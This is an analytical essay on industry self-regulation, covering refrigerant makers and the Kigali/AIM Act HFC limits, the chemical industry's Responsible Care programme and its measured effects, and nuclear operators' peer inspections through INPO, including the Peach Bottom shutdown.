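In the mid-2000s Congress was considering climate bills that would have covered HFCs along with other greenhouse gases. The industry expected these bills to be disproportionately expensive for equipment makers, and a separate phase-down under the Montreal Protocol looked cheaper and more familiar. The bills were an outside threat that came early enough to explain why the industry started lobbying a decade before Kigali.

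Yurek gave more weight to exports. The fastest-growing markets for cooling were overseas, and a global limit would push those markets towards equipment that American factories already made. Delay would hurt American manufacturers because patents on the new technology were running out, and foreign competitors would become much keener on a phase-down once they could copy the technology. If the United States stayed outside the treaty, its manufacturers also risked losing access to foreign markets after 2032.

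Manufacturers also wanted to avoid designing different products for different states. California, for instance, has enforced its own limit on commercial refrigeration since 2022. In September 2022, ten business groups, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, urged the Senate to ratify the amendment, and the Senate approved it on 21 September.

### The forecast of 33,000 jobs

The industry's main evidence was JMS Consulting and Inforum's *Economic Impacts of U.S. Ratification of the Kigali Amendment* (2018), which forecast the state of American industry in 2027 with and without ratification. AHRI commissioned it with the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, a lobby that had opposed controls on CFCs under an earlier name.

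| | 2016 | 2027 without ratification | 2027 with ratification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | 138,400 | 195,500 | 228,300 |
| Manufacturing output | $56.7 billion | $84.0 billion | $96.5 billion |
| Equipment exports | $6.8 billion | $11.0 billion | $16.0 billion |
| Equipment imports | $18.5 billion | $34.5 billion | $27.9 billion |

These figures are better evidence of what the industry expected than of the treaty's effects. The consultants interviewed economists at the producing companies, built the two trade scenarios from their answers, and then calculated the resulting output and jobs. Higher exports and lower imports together come to about $11.5 billion, nearly all of the $12.5 billion gain in output, so the consultants largely assumed the benefit they forecast.

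More than half of the assumed trade gain comes from keeping out imports, many of which used older technology. This resembles raising rivals' costs, because the limit would burden foreign manufacturers more than the American companies that had prepared for it.

Politicians then overstated ratification's effect on jobs. By 2022 the AIM Act was already in force, and Yurek attributed the 33,000 jobs to that law, about 17,000 of which depended on the extra exports ratification would bring. But according to S&P Global (2022), the White House credited ratification with all 33,000.

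The same two groups paid for JMS Consulting and Inforum's *Consumer Cost Impacts of U.S. Ratification of the Kigali Amendment* (2018), which predicted that buyers would pay about the same over the life of an air conditioner. The consultants assumed that new equipment would cost 10 percent more but use slightly less electricity and leak half as much refrigerant. They also expected average refrigerant prices to stay roughly level if the U.S. ratified the amendment promptly.

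### Who objected

China and India resisted parts of the Kigali deal because they feared it would shut out some of their chemical manufacturers or raise prices for consumers. In the United States, most of the objections came from businesses that had to buy, install or store the new equipment.

HARDI, the trade association for American heating and cooling distributors, was one of the objectors. It had supported the AIM Act, but in December 2021 it sued the EPA over the agency's first rules under the act, as Bloomberg Law's *Cooling and Heating Groups Sue EPA for ‘Overreach’ in HFC Rule* (2021) reported. HARDI said the rules went beyond what Congress had authorised and would raise costs for distributors and contractors.

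In 2023 the EPA set global warming potential limits for new equipment in more than 40 product categories. NRDC says industry largely supported the limits, but several trade groups petitioned or sued for changes. A semiconductor association asked for more time because suitable chip-making equipment would not be ready. Supermarkets, which typically keep 1 or 2 percent of sales as profit, faced higher purchase costs.

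The transition in home air conditioning was also rougher than the industry had forecast. Manufacturers had to stop making new systems with an older refrigerant, R-410A, at the start of 2025. Many switched to R-454B, but contractors struggled to find enough of it to install the new units, and distributors were left with unsold R-410A equipment.

The EPA set a deadline for installing this old stock, then proposed to remove the deadline. One commenter warned that companies could pass off newer R-410A parts as old ones, and another that the change might encourage smuggling. The EPA accepted that enforcement could be harder but went ahead, reasoning that the legal stock would keep shrinking. An inspector now has to establish when a unit was made or imported, which is harder than checking whether a contractor is still installing that type.

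### The EPA loosens the rules

The EPA proposed weaker equipment rules in October 2025 and published the final version, *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons*, on 26 May 2026. The 2023 rule would have required new supermarket systems to use refrigerants with a GWP below 150 or 300, depending on their size and design, from January 2027. The new rule allows up to 1,400 in those systems and up to 700 in cold-storage warehouses until 2032. Some chip-making equipment has until 2030 to comply.

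The EPA accepted that supermarkets already had alternatives. One commenter counted about 4,100 American stores using carbon dioxide as a refrigerant by the end of 2024. But the agency concluded that some retailers needed more time because of local building codes, a shortage of trained technicians and limited supplies of equipment.

In its announcement, the EPA (2026) claimed savings of more than $2.4 billion. Up to $1.5 billion of that depended on a separate proposal about refrigerated transport. The final rule itself accounted for $976 million, spread over 25 years, or about $56 million a year. Even if supermarkets pass on every dollar, each American would save roughly 16 cents a year.

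That estimate also leaves out an important cost. The AIM Act's cap continues to fall, so supermarkets that install more HFC systems will compete with everyone else for a shrinking supply. The EPA conceded that this might raise HFC prices, but did not estimate by how much. HARDI put the extra refrigerant costs at nearly $8 billion, according to ACHR News' *EPA Rollbacks May Drive Up AC and Refrigeration Costs, Manufacturers Warn*. HARDI's members had an interest in a high number, but the mechanism is plausible, and it explains why home air conditioner installers care about what supermarkets buy. The EPA also projected that the rollback would add emissions equivalent to 68 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050, according to McKenna (2026), *EPA Rollbacks Could Raise AC, Refrigeration Costs, Not Promised Savings*.

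### Does money already spent create defenders?

AHRI and the Alliance criticized the final rule on the day the EPA announced it. They said in a joint statement that manufacturers had redesigned products, retooled factories and trained workers to meet the original dates (HPAC, *AHRI*, 2026). In June they sued the EPA to overturn the delay. In August they asked for a quick hearing, citing "nonrecoverable" costs to companies that had invested in compliance (Cheuk, *Industry groups ask DC Circuit to fast-track lawsuit over HFC rollback*, 2026). Their timetable would allow a ruling as early as 2027.

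Paying to comply with a limit can change a firm's position on it. Suppose a manufacturer earns 60 from its old product if there is no limit. Under a limit, it would earn 90 from a new product, but only after spending 50 on a production line. Before it spends anything, it opposes the limit, which would leave it with 40 instead of 60. Once it has spent the 50 and can't get the money back, it earns 90 if the limit stays and at most 60 if the limit is removed, so it has a reason to defend the limit.

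The change happens only if the limit protects what the firm invested in. If the new product earned only 55 with the limit in force, the firm would still prefer no limit, however much it had spent. American manufacturers did expect protection. SEJ's *EPA’s HFC Delay Tests Trump’s Made in America Agenda* reports that they said the delay would help Chinese appliance makers, presumably because more of the older equipment could stay on the market.

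HARDI's record fits this explanation. It sued the EPA in 2021 for restricting too much, then sued again in June 2026, alongside two contractors' associations, for loosening the limits too much. Contracting Business' *HVACR Industry Associations Challenge EPA Technology Transition Rule* reports that the groups opposed the delays for supermarkets and warehouses but welcomed the permission to install old stock, which their members still had to sell. They supported or opposed each provision based on how it would affect their members' costs.

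Past spending is a weaker explanation for why the industry initially supported a phase-down. Equipment makers were lobbying by the mid-2000s, long before AHRI's members committed $5 billion in 2015 to research and new equipment for the transition. The prospect of exports and the threat of costlier climate laws came before that commitment. Those companies still hope to profit from the new equipment, so their 2026 lawsuit does not prove that past spending was decisive. The word "nonrecoverable" is not strong evidence either, since anyone asking a court to act quickly has good reason to emphasise losses that a later victory could not repair.

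Not every manufacturer defended the rules. Alta Refrigeration, a Georgia company, also sued the EPA, arguing that the agency had not loosened the rules enough (McKenna, 2026, *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*).

The limits that survived were mostly those that companies had already met. Some commenters asked the EPA to drop the GWP limit of 700 for new home air conditioners. The agency said this was outside the scope of its proposal and noted that American manufacturers were already selling compliant systems. By then, according to AHRI and the Alliance, more than 90 percent of new residential and light commercial equipment used the newer refrigerants. The EPA relaxed the limit for supermarkets, where far fewer buyers had switched. Manufacturers of home air conditioners may have defended their limit because they had invested in meeting it, or the EPA may have seen little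 reason to relax a limit that companies were already meeting.

Some companies defended the old deadlines, but the EPA changed them anyway. The agency said it had considered the interests of firms that had relied on the deadlines, but that those interests did not oblige it to keep the deadlines. It added that manufacturers could still sell the equipment they had developed, although the new rule no longer required supermarkets to buy it. The AIM Act's cap remained in place because only Congress could change it.

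## Did Responsible Care change what chemical firms did?

The refrigerant makers had something new to sell when they accepted limits. Most chemical companies had no such product when they turned to Responsible Care after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal. They hoped to gain public trust. The programme is a set of safety and environmental codes that chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted in some form by 2000. American law requires large chemical plants to report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners take part, so researchers have been able to compare members with non-members.

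### From a one-page statement to a condition of membership

Responsible Care began in Canada, before Bhopal. In the early 1980s Dow Canada surveyed people at different distances from its plants. Those within six kilometres had opinions about Dow itself, while those farther away judged Dow by their opinion of the whole industry. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004) describe in *Responsible Care* how this finding persuaded Dow and several other companies to act together.

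The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a one-page statement of good intentions in 1979, but members did not have to sign it. A dozen signed in 1983. Others held back, partly because their lawyers feared that after an accident a judge would use the statement to decide whether a company had taken enough care. Bhopal and a poll showing wide public distrust led the association to make signing a condition of membership in 1984. Members also hoped to avoid the kind of regulation they saw spreading in the United States, and the Canadian government was reviewing its law on toxic substances at the time.

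American companies had similar worries. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). The chairman of Union Carbide, whose Bhopal plant had leaked, said of the disaster, "This is an industry issue." He had an interest in spreading the blame, but executives at other companies agreed.

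Sources disagree about when the American programme started. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) gives 1988, while King and Lenox say that members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, ratified it in October 1989. The association's board made adoption compulsory for members that year, so 1989 is the better date for judging the programme's effects.

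### What members had to do

The American programme consisted of ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning and relations with neighbours, pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, and the handling of products after sale. They specified procedures but not results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices.

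Each company chose its own targets and moved at its own pace. Once a year it assessed its own progress and sent the results, signed by its chief executive, to the association. Nash reports that at first only a consultant saw individual companies' progress, and that there was no deadline. In 1996 the association's board told members to have every practice in place by the end of 1999.

The Canadian association doubled its fees to pay for Responsible Care, and its members also had to train staff, write procedures, hold meetings with neighbours and appoint a coordinator. These costs fell hardest on small companies, many of which belonged to other trade associations. But one of the association's vice presidents said that, as of 1998, only one company had ever left because of the cost of complying. This suggests that either the costs were modest or the other benefits of membership justified them.

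The American association said it would expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it has never acknowledged expelling one. Its board consisted of executives from the companies it was supposed to discipline, and antitrust law limited the penalties that competitors could impose on one another. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Canadian officials also warned that expelling a company would end the association's influence over it, while its next accident would still damage everyone's reputation.

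Antitrust law cannot be the whole explanation, because the association of chemical distributors did remove members. It ended three memberships in 1995 and nine more after 1998, when companies refused to let outsiders check their compliance. Distributors had a commercial reason to accept outside checks, because the manufacturers that supplied them were already inspecting their sites, each in its own way, and a single audit was less trouble.

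Without audits, it was hard to tell whether manufacturers were following the codes. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, identified collective-action problems in the programme. In 1992 a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, telephoned 192 participating plants and asked nine questions about policies the programme required them to make public. Li and colleagues report that 58 percent responded, and that only 17 percent of those, about 19 plants, answered every question. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

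### Members started dirtier and improved more slowly

King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution, using the releases that 3,606 chemical plants reported to the EPA's Toxics Release Inventory between 1987 and 1996. About 1,500 firms owned these plants. Only 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants.

Because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, King and Lenox weighted emissions of each of 246 chemicals by how small a spill the law treats as an emergency. The threshold is one pound for the most toxic substances, such as arsenic, and 5,000 pounds for relatively harmless ones, such as isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

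They also had to account for differences between branches of the industry, because a plant making artificial fibres normally pollutes more than one bottling industrial gases. For each narrow branch in each year, they estimated a plant's expected emissions from its number of employees. A plant's score was the difference between its actual and expected emissions, and a firm's score was the average across its plants, weighted by size.

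Large firms, firms that concentrated on chemicals and firms with well-known names were the most likely to belong to Responsible Care, as the theory of shared reputation predicts. But members polluted more than comparable firms and tended to operate in the dirtier branches of the industry. Such firms had more to learn from others and more to gain from looking respectable.

After 1990, members' scores improved more slowly than non-members', by about 0.045 of a standard deviation a year. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed characteristics of each firm, but that test is weak because it relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Neither method showed evidence that members improved faster.

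King and Lenox also compared emissions before and after the programme began. From 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by about 2. They suggest that the programme may have led campaigners to concentrate on companies outside it. If so, it did some good by increasing pressure on non-members, not by changing its members' behaviour, and a comparison between the two groups would miss that benefit.

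There are other reasons for caution. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier. The statistical models explain only a small part of why some firms improved more than others. The estimates of plant size also relied partly on yearly changes in output, which companies reported inconsistently. For a 20 percent fall, they might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

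### Correcting for who joined

The larger problem is that firms chose whether to join. If firms joined because their pollution was hard to reduce, their slow progress might reflect that rather than the programme. If responsible firms joined, the programme would get credit for cuts they would have made anyway.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of their study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this by using conditions at a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. If local politicians press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, that gives the whole company more reason to join but does not directly change emissions at its plant in Louisiana. They then tested whether this predicted membership was associated with lower pollution at the plant in question. They also used other predictors, such as whether the company had belonged to the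 trade association before Responsible Care existed.

In a simple comparison covering 1988 to 2001, members' plants released roughly a quarter more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than otherwise similar plants. After this correction, the gap fell to about 5 percent, with a plausible range from 2 percent less pollution to 12 percent more. Much of the original gap therefore reflected which firms had joined. When the researchers let the effect vary over time, they found that membership raised pollution by 7 to 9 percent.

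The effect was larger in the version published in 2013, where membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of reductions.

Measuring pollution per employee does not explain the early version's smaller figure, because the published estimate for pollution intensity is 15.1 percent. The difference most likely comes from the extra plants in the published study, which covers 3,278 rather than 2,735, or from changes to the statistical model. Since 15.9 percent is above the top of the earlier range, the size of the effect is much less certain than the lack of improvement.

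The method also depends on the assumption that a company that learns to pollute less at one plant does not apply the lesson at its others. This is open to doubt, because spreading good practice was one of the programme's purposes, and large companies presumably do it internally too. Statistical checks did not reveal a problem, but they cannot prove that the assumption holds.

One possible reason that joining made companies pollute more is that inspectors paid less attention to members. Another is that managers treated membership as a substitute for cutting emissions. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could not test these explanations, but they found that the dirtiest plants fared better under the programme than cleaner ones, perhaps because they had more to learn.

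### Why the industry's own figures look better

The Canadian association reported that its members cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63 percent between 1992 and 1999, while their output grew. Emissions of known carcinogens fell by 72 percent. Members also reported a steady decline in workplace injuries.

These figures show that Canadian plants became cleaner, but not that Responsible Care made them so. One of the biggest reductions, 94 percent, was in CFCs, which governments were phasing out by law. Companies also had to report their emissions to the government, and many took part in a separate government programme to reduce toxic releases. Because the association's members accounted for more than 90 percent of Canada's chemical manufacturing capacity, there were few non-members to compare them with. Moffet and colleagues found that both insiders and outsiders still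 credited Responsible Care with getting every member to make cuts, not just the leaders.

An uncorrected comparison of American members' plants with other plants is misleading, though a trade association could present it as proof of success. Between 1990 and 2000, average air pollution per employee, weighted by toxicity, fell by 11.8 percent a year at members' plants and only 2.6 percent a year at others. Over ten years, those rates would amount to cuts of about 72 and 23 percent.

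But members' plants had been emitting about three times as much per employee as non-members' plants, and plants that pollute heavily for their type tend to improve faster. Suppose a member's plant cuts its emissions from 300 to 100, while the average non-member's goes from 100 to 80. The member looks much better, but if an equally dirty non-member went from 300 to 90 over the same years, membership achieved nothing. A few extremely dirty plants can also dominate the average, so large clean-ups at those plants can hide slow progress elsewhere.

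Accident rates per plant are also hard to compare, because members' plants were larger. Between 1995 and 2010, serious accidents occurred in 0.81 percent of plant-years at members' sites and 0.64 percent at others. But members' plants had about two and a half times as many employees on average in the data that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used, so an individual worker may well have been safer at a member's plant.

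### Fewer accidents, at least at first

Pollution may not be the fairest test of a programme that companies adopted after a catastrophic accident. Managers might have put process safety ahead of emissions. Accidents are also expensive in their own right, costing the American chemical industry $3 billion to $5 billion a year according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

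In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, the same two researchers (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined accidents at 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. To correct for differences between companies that joined and those that didn't, they used pollution rules that might push a company towards membership but should not affect safety at its plants. They found that membership significantly reduced accidents that killed at least one worker or put three or more in hospital.

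This is the best evidence that Responsible Care reduced harm, but the benefit does not seem to have lasted. Li and colleagues applied a similar method to 1995 to 2010 and found no significant effect. Members may have made the easy improvements early, or other companies may have caught up. A 1992 federal safety standard for chemical processes applied to companies inside and outside the programme, which would have narrowed any gap.

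### Reassuring investors

Barnett and King used share prices to test whether the programme limited the damage that one company's accident did to others. They found 359 possible cases in newspapers and kept the 92 accidents that hurt or killed someone and did not coincide with other major company news. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. On average, the company at fault lost about 1 percent of its value over five days. Other firms' losses had grown after Bhopal but shrank once Responsible Care was in place.

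We cannot separate the programme's effect from the effects of fading memories or new safety laws by simply comparing the years before and after 1989. But Barnett and King also found signs that the programme reduced the harm that members' accidents, in particular, did to the rest of the industry. Fading memories would presumably have softened the reaction to non-members' accidents too, so this finding makes it more likely that the programme helped.

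Responsible Care could have protected chemical firms' share prices after a competitor's accident without making any plant cleaner or safer. Companies gave thousands of plant tours and told local officials about the risks. Their trade association spent millions of dollars on advertising and was ready to answer questions after an accident. Investors who already know what a plant handles learn less about the industry from an accident there, so they have less reason to sell shares in other chemical firms.

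King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with fishing. A fishing community that catches too much runs out of fish, and public relations can't prevent that. Chemical companies that pollute too much suffer only if other people notice and respond, so their association can protect them by changing perceptions instead of emissions. Efforts to change perceptions worked better on investors than on the public, though. A 1999 survey for the Canadian association found that people still thought the industry did "no better than a fair job" of minimising risks to health and the environment.

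### Outside auditors

From 1994, the American association offered members an optional review by a team of industry managers and selected outsiders. The reviewers checked, for instance, whether a company had a written plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who could read it. By July 2000, about half the members had gone through a review.

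Some customers wanted something stricter than Responsible Care. In 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that their main suppliers would need certification under the environmental standard ISO 14001. The chemical association argued that Responsible Care was at least equivalent, but Nash reports that Ford was sceptical and insisted on an independent audit. Responsible Care was also doing less to set companies apart. By 2002, according to Li and colleagues, the association recognised that American regulation had caught up with the programme's requirements and that companies were beginning to distance themselves from it.

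In June 2002 the association approved compulsory third-party certification. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to obtain their first certificate, which they had to renew every three years. They could choose a version that combined Responsible Care with ISO 14001, which suited companies whose customers required ISO 14001 certification.

Li and colleagues compared how accidents changed after 2005 at members' and non-members' plants. They found no significant effect from certification in their 2014 paper or in the later, published version, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, which covered 1,136 plants. But serious accidents are so rare that only a large effect would have been easy to detect. At the average rate in their 2014 data, members' plants would have had about 20 accidents between 2005 and 2010.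 Even if certification had prevented a third of them, a difference of six or seven could easily have been due to chance.

The evidence on pollution is more encouraging. Li and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, which found that after certification began, members cut pollution more than non-members did, and by enough to outweigh the earlier increase. This suggests that the lack of outside checks was one of the original programme's main weaknesses. But customers and regulators were also demanding more from chemical companies by then, so the evidence is not conclusive.

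### Did it ever cost members sales?

The American codes did not limit how much a company could produce or require it to withdraw any particular product. Even after 2005, auditors certified management practices. Responsible Care was therefore a standard for working practice and disclosure, by the distinctions drawn at the start. It imposed costs, but a company could comply fully and still sell more every year.

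Responsible Care's rules on distribution and product handling came closest to restricting trade. Nash describes a study of 16 medium-sized chemical companies, all of which had begun to demand more of their distributors because of Responsible Care. A handful had stopped using distributors that did not meet these demands. Those distributors lost business, but the manufacturers could usually send their products through another distributor.

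There is some evidence of lost sales in Canada. Moffet and colleagues report that a researcher who interviewed people at three companies there found "grudging acceptance" that they would lose sales to customers who did not meet Responsible Care standards. Moffet and colleagues give no figure for the losses, and three companies are too few to show how common such losses were.

When the Canadian government wanted stronger powers over toxic substances, Canadian members and their association lobbied against some of the proposed changes to the law. The association increasingly cited Responsible Care as a reason not to regulate its members.

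## Why did nuclear operators submit to inspection by their rivals?

American nuclear operators accepted outside inspection much sooner after their own disaster than American chemical companies did, which assessed their own compliance with Responsible Care for more than a decade. In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a power station in Pennsylvania. By December, the utilities that ran the country's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that sends teams of engineers, many borrowed from other utilities, to inspect each plant. The utilities pay for it, and no law requires them to join.

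### Hostages of each other

The main account of INPO's early years is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on well over 100 interviews. Its title echoes a speech by Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, who told other chief executives that each company with a reactor licence was "a hostage of every other licensee". Officials told Rees that before the accident each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself".

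A utility could run its own reactors perfectly and still lose them if an accident elsewhere turned the public against nuclear power. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, point out that governments could consider closing every reactor because there are other ways to generate electricity. They say a bank has less reason to fear that a competitor's recklessness will close it, because governments regard banking as essential. McCarthy's fear was reasonable, since Germany phased out nuclear power after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan.

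Operators also shared some of the financial risk. The blogger Jack Devanney argues that the Price-Anderson Act, which limits operators' liability, had in effect made them one another's insurers, and that they realised this only after Three Mile Island.

The government was threatening to act as well. The presidential commission on the accident called for strict standards from a new regulator, and told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities founded INPO two months later, partly hoping to avoid tighter federal control. According to the National Academies, an industry committee led by an executive of the Chicago utility Commonwealth Edison had also recommended such an institute.

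### From inspection to pressure

The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. According to its report, *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), INPO at the time inspected 66 sites, each about every two years, with teams of about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest joined for a single inspection and could not come from the company that owned the plant. Each team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two more writing and reviewing its report. The inspectors watched operators handle exercises on a simulator and examined how managers dealt with problems.

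Borrowed inspectors know how a plant works and can take good ideas back to their own plants. INPO also pays its own staff as much as the industry does, which helps it avoid the shortage of expertise common among government inspectors. Its budget in 2010 was $99 million, or a little under $1 million for each of the country's 104 reactors.

INPO gives every plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. It shows the report only to the plant's owner, but once a year its president shows every plant's grade to the chief executives at a private meeting. One chief executive told Rees that this "hits you right between the eyeballs" and called the method "management by embarrassment". In Rees's account, which Taylor and Wolak quote, the owners of the best plants receive praise and a plaque, while the owners of the worst have to discuss their problems in front of their peers. By 2011, a chief executive whose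 plant received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. Other companies might then lend staff to help.

Insurance adds a financial penalty. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, covers damage at nuclear sites and the cost of interrupted power. It charges lower premiums to plants with good INPO grades. Because a mutual insurer's members ultimately pay for its losses, careful operators have reason to want careless ones to pay more. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equally good oversight. None had ever tried, and the oil spill commission thought NEIL's board would quickly consider ending the utility's cover.

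INPO cannot order a plant to close, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can. The two bodies meet four times a year, and INPO tells the NRC when it finds serious problems at a plant. A utility that ignores its peers therefore risks losing permission to operate.

### Two years of warnings at Peach Bottom

INPO's reputation for toughness owes much to Peach Bottom, a two-reactor station in Pennsylvania run by Philadelphia Electric. In January 1988 the company's president, John Austin (1988), sent the NRC a letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, had written to a committee of the company's board. Pate's letter recounts INPO's warnings and gives their dates.

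In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found that the plant's performance was declining. They told the chief executive that supervisors avoided confronting staff over poor work and that its managers expected head office to overrule them if they were strict. INPO returned a year later, ahead of schedule, and gave the plant a 5. Executives reacted defensively, so Pate wrote to the chief executive again and met him privately in April 1986. INPO inspected early again in October 1986, saw some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

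Government pressure did not solve the problem either. In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 for repeated errors by operators, whose attitude it called complacent. The NRC's chairman met the company's chief executive in November.

Late that year, Philadelphia Electric hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The engineers complained to the company's managers about the operators' conduct, and when this had no effect, they went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987, after investigators had confirmed the initial information, the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down, as Stello (1988) recounts in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*. This was 27 months after INPO's December 1984 inspection and almost 15 months after INPO rated the plant a 5.

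The company's own inquiry produced allegations that nearly every control-room operator had slept or been inattentive on duty at some point. Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

The oil spill commission says that INPO's inspectors reported employees sleeping and that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown. Pate's letter does not support this. His inspectors had criticised supervision and attitudes, but he credits the General Electric engineers with exposing the operators' conduct and says INPO did not learn how widespread the sleeping was until May 1987. Inspectors on a scheduled visit are unlikely to see what people do on an ordinary night shift.

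INPO had more influence after the shutdown. It assembled a panel of five industry advisers at the request of Philadelphia Electric's chief executive, but the company sent the NRC a recovery plan without giving the panel a proper chance to review it. The company blamed the plant's staff, while INPO and the panel blamed head office. In September 1987 INPO rated Peach Bottom 5 again. When inspectors presented their findings the next month, the chief executive asked why they were raising these problems when the company had just reorganised.

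Pate then wrote to the board that the operators' behaviour was an embarrassment "to the industry and to the nation". He asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the plant's other owners and the NRC. Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, according to the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). Other senior managers took early retirement.

By the time the company's leaders left, the plant had been idle for ten months. The NRC voted to let it restart only in April 1989. The Los Angeles Times, in *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, put the cost of the shutdown at about $250 million, including replacement power, plant modifications and the company's share of a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in the NRC's history. INPO had been making similar criticisms since 1984, but they led to the departure of the company's leaders only once the company needed the NRC's permission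 to reopen the plant.

### Did plants become safer?

In the early 1970s American reactors produced less than half the electricity they could have generated by running at full power all year. By 2010 this share, known as the capacity factor, was almost 91 percent. Taylor and Wolak also cite a 1996 study by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, which found that the risk of an unplanned outage fell after Three Mile Island, and fell most at the plants where it had been highest. The United States has had no major nuclear accident since 1979, but such accidents are so rare that this is weak evidence.

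The outage figures are better evidence, and they fit the theory that INPO helped, since it paid most attention to weak plants. But those plants also had the most room to improve, and the NRC was changing its oversight at the same time. Outage risk was already falling before the accident as operators gained experience, although it fell faster afterwards. A performance index compiled by INPO nearly doubled between 1995 and 2004, but it counts electricity output as well as safety, so part of the gain may reflect higher output rather than lower risk.

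Operators had other reasons to run their plants better. In 1988 California's regulator set a price for the Diablo Canyon plant's electricity well above its running costs, so the owner earned more when the plant ran more. Wholesale electricity markets later gave other owners a similar incentive. The number of companies operating reactors also fell from 45 in 1995 to about 25, which spread the methods of experienced operators to more plants. France, where reactor designs were standardised and many plants shared an owner, had achieved high operating efficiency earlier.

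Researchers cannot compare INPO's members with non-members, as they did for Responsible Care, because every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO. In 1998, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a model instead and credited INPO with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, as Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. INPO probably helped, but nobody knows how much of the improvement would have happened without it.

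### Why the cost was bearable

Utilities rarely competed for customers when they founded INPO. Most had a regional monopoly, and regulators let them recover costs they had incurred prudently. If a utility spent an extra $10 million on training, it could usually pass the cost on to its customers without losing them to a cheaper supplier.

Regulated prices also reduced the temptation to take risks. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor costs $15 per megawatt-hour to run. When the wholesale price is $55, it earns $40,000 an hour above its running costs. At $3,000, which Texas prices reached in the summer of 2011, it earns almost $3 million an hour, so its owner has a strong reason to postpone a safety shutdown. An owner whose regulated price is based on its costs gains nothing extra by running during a price spike. Taylor and Wolak warn that competitive markets and ageing reactors could therefore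 make accidents more likely.

Utilities could not count on passing every cost to their customers, though. After the Peach Bottom shutdown, two public offices objected to customers paying for the replacement power. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987) then reduced the energy costs that Philadelphia Electric could recover, although the reduction combined several adjustments. Utilities therefore had a reason to spend money on preventing shutdowns, because they were more likely to recover that spending from customers than the costs of a shutdown.

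Because every operator joined, none could gain an advantage by skipping inspections. DuPont had needed a treaty to stop foreign producers from taking its CFC sales, but nuclear operators could not move their reactors abroad to escape inspection. Letting in other utilities' engineers also revealed few commercial secrets. The oil spill commission thought a similar body for offshore drilling would be harder to create, partly because inspectors might see a competitor's technology. Oil companies would also want assurance that cooperating on safety would not lead to antitrust claims.

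INPO also did not limit how much electricity its members could sell. Following its advice often helped them sell more by avoiding emergency shutdowns, and an INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple one costs roughly $10 million. On several occasions, however, INPO has pressed owners to close a plant temporarily or delay starting one, which reduced their output. INPO therefore mostly shows that competitors can police one another's operating practices, which is easier than agreeing to sell less.

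### The price of secrecy

INPO originally sent its reports to the whole industry. Rees read dozens of them and concluded from their tactful language that the inspectors were "pulling their punches". Chief executives were nervous about what such reports might reveal. INPO then began giving each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, a later head of INPO, said the change made discussions of problems more open. INPO still shares lessons with other plants, but doesn't name the plant they came from.

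Showing the grades to chief executives but not to the public preserves much of the pressure. The executives understand what a bad grade means, and an accident at another company's plant might close their own. Companies are also likely to be franker with inspectors who will not repeat what they hear to newspapers or opposing lawyers.

The public, however, cannot tell whether INPO is strict. People living near Peach Bottom could not see INPO's grades while the plant was running with a 5. Without the grades, campaigners can't press for action on INPO's warnings, and independent researchers can't check whether plants with poor grades later have more accidents. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused both INPO and the NRC of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

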